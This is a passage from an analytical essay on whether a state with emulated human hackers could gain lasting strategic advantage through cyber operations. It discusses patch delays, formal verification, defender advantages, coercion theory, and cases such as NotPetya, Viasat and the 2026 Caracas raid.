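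Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Anthropic says that customers of its code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model that anyone could buy. It attributes the difference mainly to organisation, since a company can fix its own program without reporting the flaw to a volunteer. A rival's research programme could also fix software it wrote itself, but would have to wait for the maker to fix everything else.

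### Proofs and safer languages

Some defences, such as machine-checked proofs, remove many flaws at once. Engineers state exactly what a program must do, and a second program checks every step of a mathematical argument that the code does it. If the statement covers the right things, no attacker can find a way to make the code violate it. Lohn thinks AI could increase the share of systems that have such proofs, which would leave even superhuman attackers with fewer ways in.

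Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, roughly half of it spent on reusable tools and methods. At the same rate, a program the size of Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines, would need about 11,000 person-years. A proof also doesn't cover problems outside its assumptions, such as a processor that leaks secrets through timing.

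Rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory errors removes only that kind of flaw, but costs less than a proof. Developers can get much of the benefit without rewriting anything. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its engineers wrote new code in safer languages and left most old code alone. Murphy and Stone noted in 2025 that AI systems did much worse at restructuring existing programs than at writing new ones, so they expected defenders to gain little at first and more as AI took part in designing new software. Anthropic says its newer model can help rebuild old programs in safer languages, but gives no costs.

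### From patch to installation

An attacker may study a patch before somebody installs it. Murphy and Stone point out that writing patches is not the main obstacle for most organisations. Google's Project Zero says vendors fixed 96.9% of the flaws it reported within its deadline, normally 90 days. But a British government survey found only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

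Such delays allowed two of the most damaging attacks of 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the WannaCry malware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers. At Equifax, an American credit agency, staff patched most of their systems within days of a warning in March, but missed one old application because the company relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Intruders entered through it in May and stole records on about 148 million people. Equifax took 76 days to notice them.

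Some organisations can't patch quickly. In 2014, after researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, web companies soon updated their software. Owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, no update came. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official of the US health research agency ARPA-H says that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, against 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

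The time during which a known flaw is open to attack is roughly

exposure = time until installation − time the attacker needs to build an exploit

where both times start when the patch comes out. Ablon and Bogart found that human experts took about three weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit. In the experiment on Windows patches, AI agents triggered most of the flaws within six hours, though they turned fewer into full exploits. The table compares an attacker who needs three weeks with one who needs six hours.

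| Time until installation | Exposure if the exploit takes three weeks | Exposure if it takes six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | Almost 14 days |
| 75 days | 54 days | Almost 75 days |
| 491 days | 470 days | Almost 491 days |

An emulation running at 100 times human speed could do three weeks' work in about five hours, only an hour less than an attacker who needs six. For flaws that already have a patch, emulation would therefore be little faster than the AI agents anyone can use. A rival that installed patches in two days instead of 75 would remove almost all of its exposure to attacks on these flaws, whoever the attacker was.

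Patches can also point attackers to flaws that remain open. Murphy and Stone describe a patch that Microsoft released in 2025 for its SharePoint software. Within days, Chinese state hackers were using a similar flaw that the patch hadn't fixed.

### Organisations that adopt new tools last

Murphy and Stone think that debates about attack and defence pay too much attention to companies such as Google. Most organisations spend little on security, run old software and install updates slowly. Murphy and Stone call these "trailing-edge organizations". Until now most of them have escaped serious harm because the few skilled attackers had little reason to spend time on them. Cheap automated attackers would remove that protection.

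AI would also help these organisations defend themselves, for example by keeping a list of every machine and program they own, which might have prevented the Equifax breach. But every company's network is different, so each has to pay to fit the tools into its own systems. Two years after an audit listed its weaknesses, Equifax had still not carried out key recommendations. If attacks rose suddenly, many organisations would also try to hire the same few specialists at once.

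Equifax is a single case, as Murphy and Stone acknowledge, and their reasoning about profit applies less well to states. A state may ignore a hospital even if attacking it is cheap, or break into a small supplier that no criminal would bother with. But their point about scarce experts applies directly, because emulation would make experts plentiful. A rival's laboratory might be well defended but depend on universities, equipment makers and power companies that aren't.

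### What favours the defender

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber defenders have a standing advantage, and asked how AI might affect each.

| Defenders' advantage | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| They design the network and choose its settings | Small organisations could get expert help that only large ones can afford now |
| They can keep backups and manual controls | Staff may lose the skill to run things by hand |
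| They can watch everything on their own network | AI can read far more records than people can, but attackers may fool it |
| They can run powerful computers on the spot | Intruders have to use small models or send data out and risk discovery |
| An attacker has to get past every layer | Both sides get faster, and attackers can try more often |
| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Shared discoveries spread faster, but more people can attack |
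| Attacks take time to prepare | Preparation gets shorter, which weakens the advantage |
| An attack may provoke retaliation | AI may misjudge how an opponent will react |
| Most attacks are illegal | Little |

He also lists nine advantages for attackers, and thinks AI could strengthen some of them. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike. Defenders have to keep their systems running and often need approval before they act. If a defender has blocked 99.9% of the methods an attacker might use, an attacker who tries 1,000 methods at random still has a 63% chance of finding at least one open.

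Lohn gives no overall verdict. He expects AI to produce more software to defend, some of it with AI components that are easy to attack. He also expects it to speed up the search for flaws that are hard to patch, such as those in hardware. On the defensive side, he sees more room for improvement in testing and installing updates than in writing them. Administrators delay updates partly because a faulty one can do great harm, as when one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024.

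Defenders' ability to run powerful computers on site would help them more against emulated hackers than against AI agents. A small AI model can run on a captured machine, but an emulation that needs thousands of chips has to work from outside, through a connection that defenders can watch or slow down. Defenders can also add pauses, such as requiring human approval before anyone deletes a large number of files. A pause delays a legitimate user by a few minutes but cancels most of a fast hacker's speed advantage.

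### Small systems for the highest stakes

Grosse (2019), formerly head of security and privacy engineering at Google, says in *Security at Extreme Scales* that finding and patching flaws has worked reasonably well for Gmail, which together with related products runs on about two billion lines of code. He attributes this to very large investment and some luck, and thinks the most important systems need a different approach. He considers finding and patching flaws inadequate for the command of nuclear weapons, because a single failure could be catastrophic and other countries need to be able to check that the system is secure.

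He proposes much smaller computers for such tasks, closer to a Unix machine of the late 1970s than to a modern desktop. They would run only code that their owner had deliberately installed, and the whole design would be public, down to the circuit boards. Rival militaries would review and adopt the same design. He argues that the United States would gain from helping its adversaries build systems "that even we cannot hack into", since leaders who trust their communications have less reason to hand launch decisions to officers in the field.

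He admits that this would be inconvenient. Such a computer could not run most existing software, its users would need training, and the systems that combine data from many sensors would have to stay complicated. Its software would have to change slowly enough for reviewers to keep up, but quickly enough to receive urgent patches.

A state that feared emulated hackers might be drawn to small systems, because one that is small enough may have no flaws left to find, so extra hackers would gain nothing. The seL4 kernel shows that proving a system correct is practical at that size. But an emulation programme could not run on such systems, because its microscopes, tracing software and simulations need large and changing programs. A rival could therefore protect its military hotline this way and still leave its research open to attack.

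### A rival with human staff only

Emulated hackers would have their largest advantage over a rival whose defenders had no automated help, but any serious rival now seems likely to have some. All seven finalists in DARPA's competition agreed to open-source their systems, and DARPA released four on the day it announced the results. Companies already use commercial models to repair thousands of flaws. Defenders will probably have years to improve these tools before they face emulated hackers.

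A rival might still lack the best models. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and it has announced that the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to two later models. A state that relied on foreign AI could lose access to it in a crisis, though it could keep using any open models it had already downloaded. Even in a well-equipped country, many hospitals and small suppliers may still have no automated defence tools, or nobody to run them.

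### A rival with AI tools but no emulations

Good AI tools would shrink the leader's proportional lead over a rival that had much the same tools. Suppose the rival's human experts do one unit of searching, the leader's emulated hackers do 100, and AI agents add the same amount to each side. The standard model of a race between two searchers then gives the following results.

| Searching by AI agents on each side | Leader's effort compared with the rival's | Chance that the rival finds a given flaw first |
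|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 1% |
| 10 units | 10 times | 9% |
| 100 units | 2 times | 34% |
| 1,000 units | 1.1 times | 48% |

If AI agents do most of the searching for flaws, a hundredfold advantage in expert labour almost disappears. This is probably the biggest change that present AI tools make to the argument for emulated hackers, but it depends on the agents finding the same flaws as experts. The leader would still be searching 100 times as hard for any flaw that only an expert would notice, and those flaws would become its most valuable ones.

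AI tools still leave a shortage of people to check findings and write patches, which emulated experts would also relieve. The leader could clear its own backlog and repair its systems while its rival's backlog grew. That would make it harder for the rival to retaliate, even if the leader found no more flaws than before.

Emulated hackers would keep their largest advantage over automated defences after the break-in. An AI tool can patch a flaw in a program, but a hacker may get in with a stolen password or a persuasive message instead. The rival's tools would then have to detect an intruder who behaves like an ordinary employee, and skilled emulated operators would be better at passing for one than most attackers today.

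### A rival that gets emulations months later

When the rival's own emulated experts start work, they can search its software, sort its backlog and read its network records as fast as the attackers work. The rival could copy its best administrators, who already know its systems, while the attackers would have had to learn them from outside. A shortage of hardware might limit the rival to a few emulations at first, and it would have to decide which systems to protect.

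Even if these experts found and patched every flaw in a day, the patches would still take time to reach the machines. The leader's advantage against a particular organisation therefore lasts for

lead + time that organisation takes to install patches

A six-month lead gives an advantage that lasts little more than six months against a laboratory that installs patches in two days, eight or nine months against an organisation that takes 60 to 90 days, and about 22 months against a health service that takes 491 days. Emulated administrators could shorten patch testing, which Lohn considers the best opportunity, but somebody still has to take a hospital scanner out of use to update it, and an old machine whose maker has closed will never get a patch.

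Installing a patch doesn't remove intruders who are already inside. Someone who entered during the second month of the lead could have created ordinary-looking accounts that keep working after the flaw is patched. Emulated analysts could search months of records for these accounts in a few days, if the organisation had kept the records and the intruders had not altered them.

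## What broad access would be worth to a state

Suppose the emulated hackers can enter most of the rival's important networks. The last step of the argument assumes that this access would give the state a lasting strategic gain, and at the extreme a decisive strategic advantage. Whether it would depends on what the state can do with the access. The state could read the rival's secrets, disable its military communications and supplies, damage its economy, make threats or slow its research.

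### Reading secrets

Intelligence collection is the use of broad access with the best record. Lohn says that the many analysts who call the effects of cyber operations small and reversible may understate the value of collecting information over a long period. Code-breaking at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 shows how much one secret can be worth. Japan asked to be allowed 70% of the United States' tonnage in large warships, but American code-breakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that it would settle for 60%. The Americans held out and got that figure, and the limit lasted until the treaty expired in 1936.

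Emulation would make it easier to read what the hackers collect. At one minute per message, 10,000 emulated analysts working at human speed could read a million messages in under two hours. AI models could do much of the sorting, leaving the emulations to judge what matters and whether an official means what he writes.

Acting on a secret can reveal how a state learned it. During the Second World War, the Allies could read many German messages, and they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy before attacking it, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. A state with human hackers has to be equally careful, because it may need months to replace lost access. A state with thousands of emulated hackers could risk acting on more of what it learned, at least against rivals that kept leaving new ways in.

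### The case for a decisive blow

The boldest claims concern disabling a rival's forces. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of people. He drew on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. Emulations of a few excellent programmers would raise the same question, although a million emulations would need 30 billion chips, at 30,000 chips each.

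Mitre's first concern is a "wonder weapon" that gives a large advantage to whoever has it first. His example is a system so good at finding and using vulnerabilities that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to retaliate with cyberattacks. The phrase adapts a nuclear strategy term for a strike that destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can launch them. Mitre presents this as a possibility to plan for and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

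To carry out such a strike, the leader would have to find every network from which its rival could retaliate, including computers that the rival's hackers had quietly rented in other countries. It would have to disable them all at about the same time and keep them disabled long enough to benefit. Even if this succeeded, the rival could still retaliate with missiles and aircraft unless the leader's hackers had disabled those as well.

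Some people imagine a takeover without destruction. The attacker would hide software on most of a country's phones and computers but leave the electricity and networks running so that it could keep listening. It would learn who holds which post and what each person fears. Then it would block the calls and messages of a few thousand important people, send forged orders in their names and threaten anyone who hesitated. This would look to the public like a series of technical faults, and the attacker could plant evidence against another country.

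This plan would require a lot of skilled labour, which emulations could supply. If one emulated officer could manage ten officials, 5,000 copies could manage 50,000. The other requirements have little to do with labour. The software would have to stay hidden on millions of devices, even though attackers are discovered sooner the more systems they enter. Officials would have to obey orders they could not confirm, even though many of them work in the same building and could ask each other in person. Police and soldiers would have to arrest people on the basis of messages. To make the new government last, the attacker would probably need loyal people in the country or an army nearby.

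### What attackers gain from temporary damage

Gartzke, a political scientist, argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that predictions of this kind are based on the assumption that attackers will do something because they could. Any driver could run over pedestrians crossing in front of the car, but almost none has a reason to. He says states use force either to conquer or to influence an opponent by threatening harm, and that the internet is usually a poor tool for both.

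Hackers cannot occupy territory, and engineers can repair most of the damage that hackers do. Gartzke illustrates this by imagining that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 with bombs that disabled ships for only days or weeks. The attack would have brought the United States into the war without much delaying its response, so it would have made sense only as preparation for an invasion. He concludes that cyber attacks mainly help states that can follow them with conventional force. These states are usually already strong, so he expects hacking to reinforce existing inequalities of power.

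Threats have a different weakness. A government told that an attacker can switch off its telephones has reason to suspect a bluff, but if the attacker proves that it can, the government learns what to repair. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose", and contrasts them with American stealth aircraft, which remained hard to detect after they were revealed in the 1990s. An attacker that wants concessions also can't stay anonymous, because the victim must know whom to satisfy.

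Cyber operations have a weak record of coercing states. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018) examined nearly 200 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only about one in twenty produced a concession. The sample includes only operations that became public, and many were espionage or harassment that may not have aimed at a concession.

Criminals have used hacking for coercion more successfully than states have. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, paid about $4.4 million to a group that had encrypted its computers. The group could reveal its attack without losing its leverage, because it had already done the damage and held the key to undo it. A state could copy this method, but states usually want policy changes, which are harder for a government to concede than a ransom is for a company to pay. A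 government that gave in also could not be sure that the intruders had left.

Lucas Kello thinks that asking whether hacking amounts to war misses its importance. *Correspondence*, an exchange in *International Security*, quotes his view that cyber technology is widening the range of possible harms between war and peace. Using a long lead in brain emulation for theft and sabotage would fit his description, since it could leave a rival much worse off without an act that anyone would call war.

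### What more hackers would change

Gartzke's point about temporary damage is weaker against an attacker who can keep going. Suppose that attackers disable a share a of the rival's working systems each day, and that its engineers restore a share r of the broken ones. Eventually,

share of systems out of action = a ÷ (a + r)

If engineers restore 20% of the disabled systems each day, attackers who disable 1% of the working ones each day keep about 5% of all systems out of action. Attackers who disable 5% a day keep 20% out of action, and those who disable 20% a day keep half. If the attacks then stopped, the share out of action would fall from half to about 5% in ten days. The damage therefore lasts about as long as the attackers can find new ways in.

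Russia could not keep up its cyberattacks after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that Russian operations became much less sophisticated within weeks, according to Just Security. The hackers had used up what they had prepared. Emulated hackers could prepare replacements while the fighting went on.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives a similar reason to expect change. Sulmeyer, who was responsible for cyber policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, says that cyber operations have almost always been tactical because attackers could not predict their effects, struggled with complicated secrecy rules and had too few experts. He expects AI agents to give these operations more strategic potential, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. Emulations would ease it too, but would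 help less with secrecy rules and unpredictable effects.

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues instead that AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective, and that defenders probably have more to gain from it. Both views could be right about emulated hackers, who could repeat an attack far more often. Repetition matters when damage is temporary, but if staff can bypass an attack by hand, repeating it doesn't make it harder to bypass. The rival could also raise r by keeping clean spare computers in storage, or disconnect its most important systems until it had rebuilt them.

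A lead in emulation would also weaken the "use and lose" problem. A state that could find new flaws every week could exploit one to prove its skill and still threaten to use the rest. Much as American adversaries knew about stealth aircraft, the rival would know that the state could hack it, but not which of its systems to repair. The strength of the threat would still depend on how far the rival believed that the state could reach a system the rival cared about, and the rival would expect the threat to fade when it had emulations of its own.

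### Viasat, NotPetya and Caracas

Three attacks show how much temporary damage can achieve. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the Ukrainian border on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. According to the company, they entered through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. Viasat eventually shipped tens of thousands of replacement modems.

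The timing suited Russia well, since Ukraine's armed forces were among the network's users. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications. He later explained that the army relied mainly on landlines, so the attack had done little to its ability to coordinate. Russia failed to take Kyiv. With many more hackers, it might also have attacked the telephone exchanges and mobile networks on the same morning, but commanders could still have sent orders by field radio or messenger.

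NotPetya, the malware released in Ukraine in 2017, shows how much economic damage a cyberattack can do. The White House put the worldwide cost at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, lost most of its computers. Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while others took orders by hand. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, the data that controlled access to the company's network survived only by luck, on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived. Maersk lost up to $300 million.

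Ten billion dollars was about 0.01% of the world's output that year. An attack a hundred times as costly would have been comparable to a mild recession spread across many countries, including the attacker's, so broad economic damage is a poor weapon for a state that trades with its rival. Careful emulated operators could confine the damage better than a self-spreading program did, but they could not keep it from reaching the victim's customers and suppliers.

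The best-documented recent military use of cyber operations came on 3 January 2026, when American forces flew into Caracas before dawn and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and other commands had helped clear a path for the aircraft. Newsmax's *Venezuela Strikes Show Power of US Cyber Warfare* (2026) reports that cyber operations disrupted Chinese-made radars and Russian-made air defences.

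The Americans apparently also used a cyberattack to cut power in Caracas. La Tercera's *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela* relays an account that unnamed American officials gave to the *New York Times*. Most people in the city lost power for a few minutes, but some districts near the base where the Americans seized Maduro lost it for up to 36 hours. The officials said the attackers had made sure that power could return quickly. Measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks, quoted in IT-Online's *Cyberattack probably took out Caracas power* (2026), show that internet connections failed at the same time as the electricity, but not why the electricity failed. American aircraft were also bombing the city, which may explain some of the longer outages.

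A blackout of a few minutes had a lasting effect because a raid was already under way. VTC News' *Ông Trump hé lộ thêm vũ khí bí mật trong chiến dịch* reports that the raid took months to prepare and involved more than 150 aircraft. Venezuela's cyber defences were weak, according to La Tercera, and its power grid was in poor condition after years of crisis. The raid therefore fits Gartzke's prediction that cyber attacks would be most useful to strong states against weak ones. We can infer little from it about what the same hackers could do to China or Russia.

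Intelligence may have mattered more than the blackout. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" behind the raid, and that this picture helped special forces seize Maduro within four minutes of landing (Matishak 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). Ellis was praising his own agency at a cybersecurity conference, so he had reason to emphasise its role.

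Attempts to pressure Venezuela from a distance had achieved less. In December 2025 its state oil company, PDVSA, blamed the United States for a cyberattack. The company said its operations were unaffected, but sources told Reuters that its systems were down and oil deliveries had stopped, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ* on enikos.gr. One source at the company attributed the trouble partly to antivirus software that staff had used against ransomware. Washington had not said whether it was involved. Space War's *What we know about the US attacks on Venezuela* (2026) describes months of growing military and economic pressure before the raid, but Maduro stayed in office until soldiers removed him.

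### Why the leader can't be sure the blow will work

A state may have thousands of ways into a rival's systems and still not know what would happen if it used them all at once. It can test a missile on a range to learn how often it works, but it cannot test a large cyber strike on the rival's real networks without risking discovery, and it cannot build accurate copies of networks it hasn't fully seen.

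The uncertainty matters most when the attack has to work everywhere. If a strike must disable n systems and has a chance p of disabling each, independently of the others, then

chance that it disables all of them = pⁿ

| Chance of disabling each system | 10 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost none |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

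More hackers would raise p. Three methods that each work 90% of the time would disable a system 99.9% of the time, if they failed for unrelated reasons. But a rival that unplugged the system would defeat all three. Shared weaknesses could help an attacker who needs to disable all 1,000 systems, since exploiting one flaw present in all of them might disable every one or none. Few uses require disabling every system. Disabling 99% of a rival's railway signals would paralyse its railways, but an attacker who disabled 99% of its nuclear forces might still face the remaining 1%.

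The leader would also need to know p, and learning it takes many trials. Even after 299 successful tests in a row, it could be only 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. If each test on a live system had a 2% chance of alerting the rival, the chance of finishing all 299 unnoticed would be about 0.2%. With a 0.1% chance per test, it would be about 74%. Emulated hackers could rehearse far more often on copies of the rival's systems, and could regularly check that their hidden programs still responded. Neither the rehearsals nor the checks would show whether the rival's staff would switch to manual controls, or whether a program would work as intended on a recently reconfigured machine.

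Using part of the arsenal on a weaker country gives some evidence of whether it works, but can also help rivals prepare. Newsmax quotes Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, who worries that publicity about Caracas could weaken later operations because adversaries study how the United States works. Others quoted there see the publicity as a useful warning to China and Russia. A rival could learn from such an operation to keep spare equipment and practise working without networks, while the leader would learn much less about whether its methods would succeed against that rival.

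A rival can also keep forces that hardly depend on networks. British missile submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain in case an attack destroys the government. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a newsletter essay by pimpale, describes using cyber attacks to delay a nuclear response while missiles destroy the rival's silos. According to the essay, even a well-executed strike would probably miss some submarines or mobile launchers, so the plan also depends on missile defences to stop the missiles they fire. One missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. A leader would have to be extremely confident before accepting that risk, and hacking alone could hardly provide that confidence.

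The rival doesn't know how well the attack would work either, so uncertainty does not make it feel safe. Mitre warns that beliefs about such capabilities could matter as much as the capabilities themselves and could lead a state to strike first by mistake. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) addresses a similar fear, that the first state to build artificial general intelligence would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, drawing on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The same approach would suit a state facing emulated hackers. Field radios, paper maps and staff who know how to use them would lower an attacker's confidence, even if the defenders never found a flaw in their systems.

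### First results and lasting superiority

The claim that hacking is the fastest route to advantage can mean that it produces usable results soonest or lasting superiority soonest. The table gives rough estimates for a state with emulated hackers.

| Use | First results | How long the gain lasts | What the state needs besides hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Hours to months | As long as the information stays useful, sometimes years | Leaders who act on it without exposing the source |
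| Disabling military communications | Minutes, after months of preparation | Hours to weeks | Forces ready to attack at once |
| Damaging the economy | Hours to days | Days to weeks, unless the attacks continue | Willingness to accept damage to its own trade |
| Coercion | Weeks, if it works at all | Until the rival repairs its systems or gets emulations | A threat the rival believes and a promise it trusts |
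| Delaying research | Months | Until the rival makes up the lost time | Progress of its own in the meantime |

The claim is probably right in the first sense. Emulated hackers could bring back useful documents on their first day, from organisations that were slow to patch their software. Emulated engineers might design a better aircraft in a week, but factories would still need years to build a fleet, and emulated biologists would have to wait for cells to grow. Some other uses, such as writing software or planning, would also be quick, but few would directly reduce a rival's strength.

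Lasting superiority is much less likely to come from hacking alone. Mitre cites research on military innovation suggesting that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to make the breakthrough. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, McIntosh (2010) expects states to compete over technologies that enhance or copy human minds, because each fears falling behind. He notes that early adopters may gain a great deal but pay more, and that late adopters can undermine their gains. A rival that got emulations a year later could copy the leader's methods, repair its own systems and avoid the leader's mistakes.

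Hacking could most plausibly produce something lasting by gaining time for slower projects. If emulated engineers and managers made the leader's arms production grow 5% a month faster than its rival's, six extra months of lead would raise its output relative to the rival's by about 34%. Hidden sabotage might supply some of those months, unless theft by the rival cancelled them. The leader's superiority would then come mostly from what its other emulations built, and it would have gained little if it had assigned them all to hacking.

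War is the exception, because an army can make a temporary advantage permanent. A leading state ready to attack could use a few hours of confusion to seize territory or capture a head of state, as the United States did in Caracas. It would be most tempted to attack near the end of its lead, when its access was about to lose its value. A few hours of confusion would be much less useful against a rival with nuclear submarines at sea.
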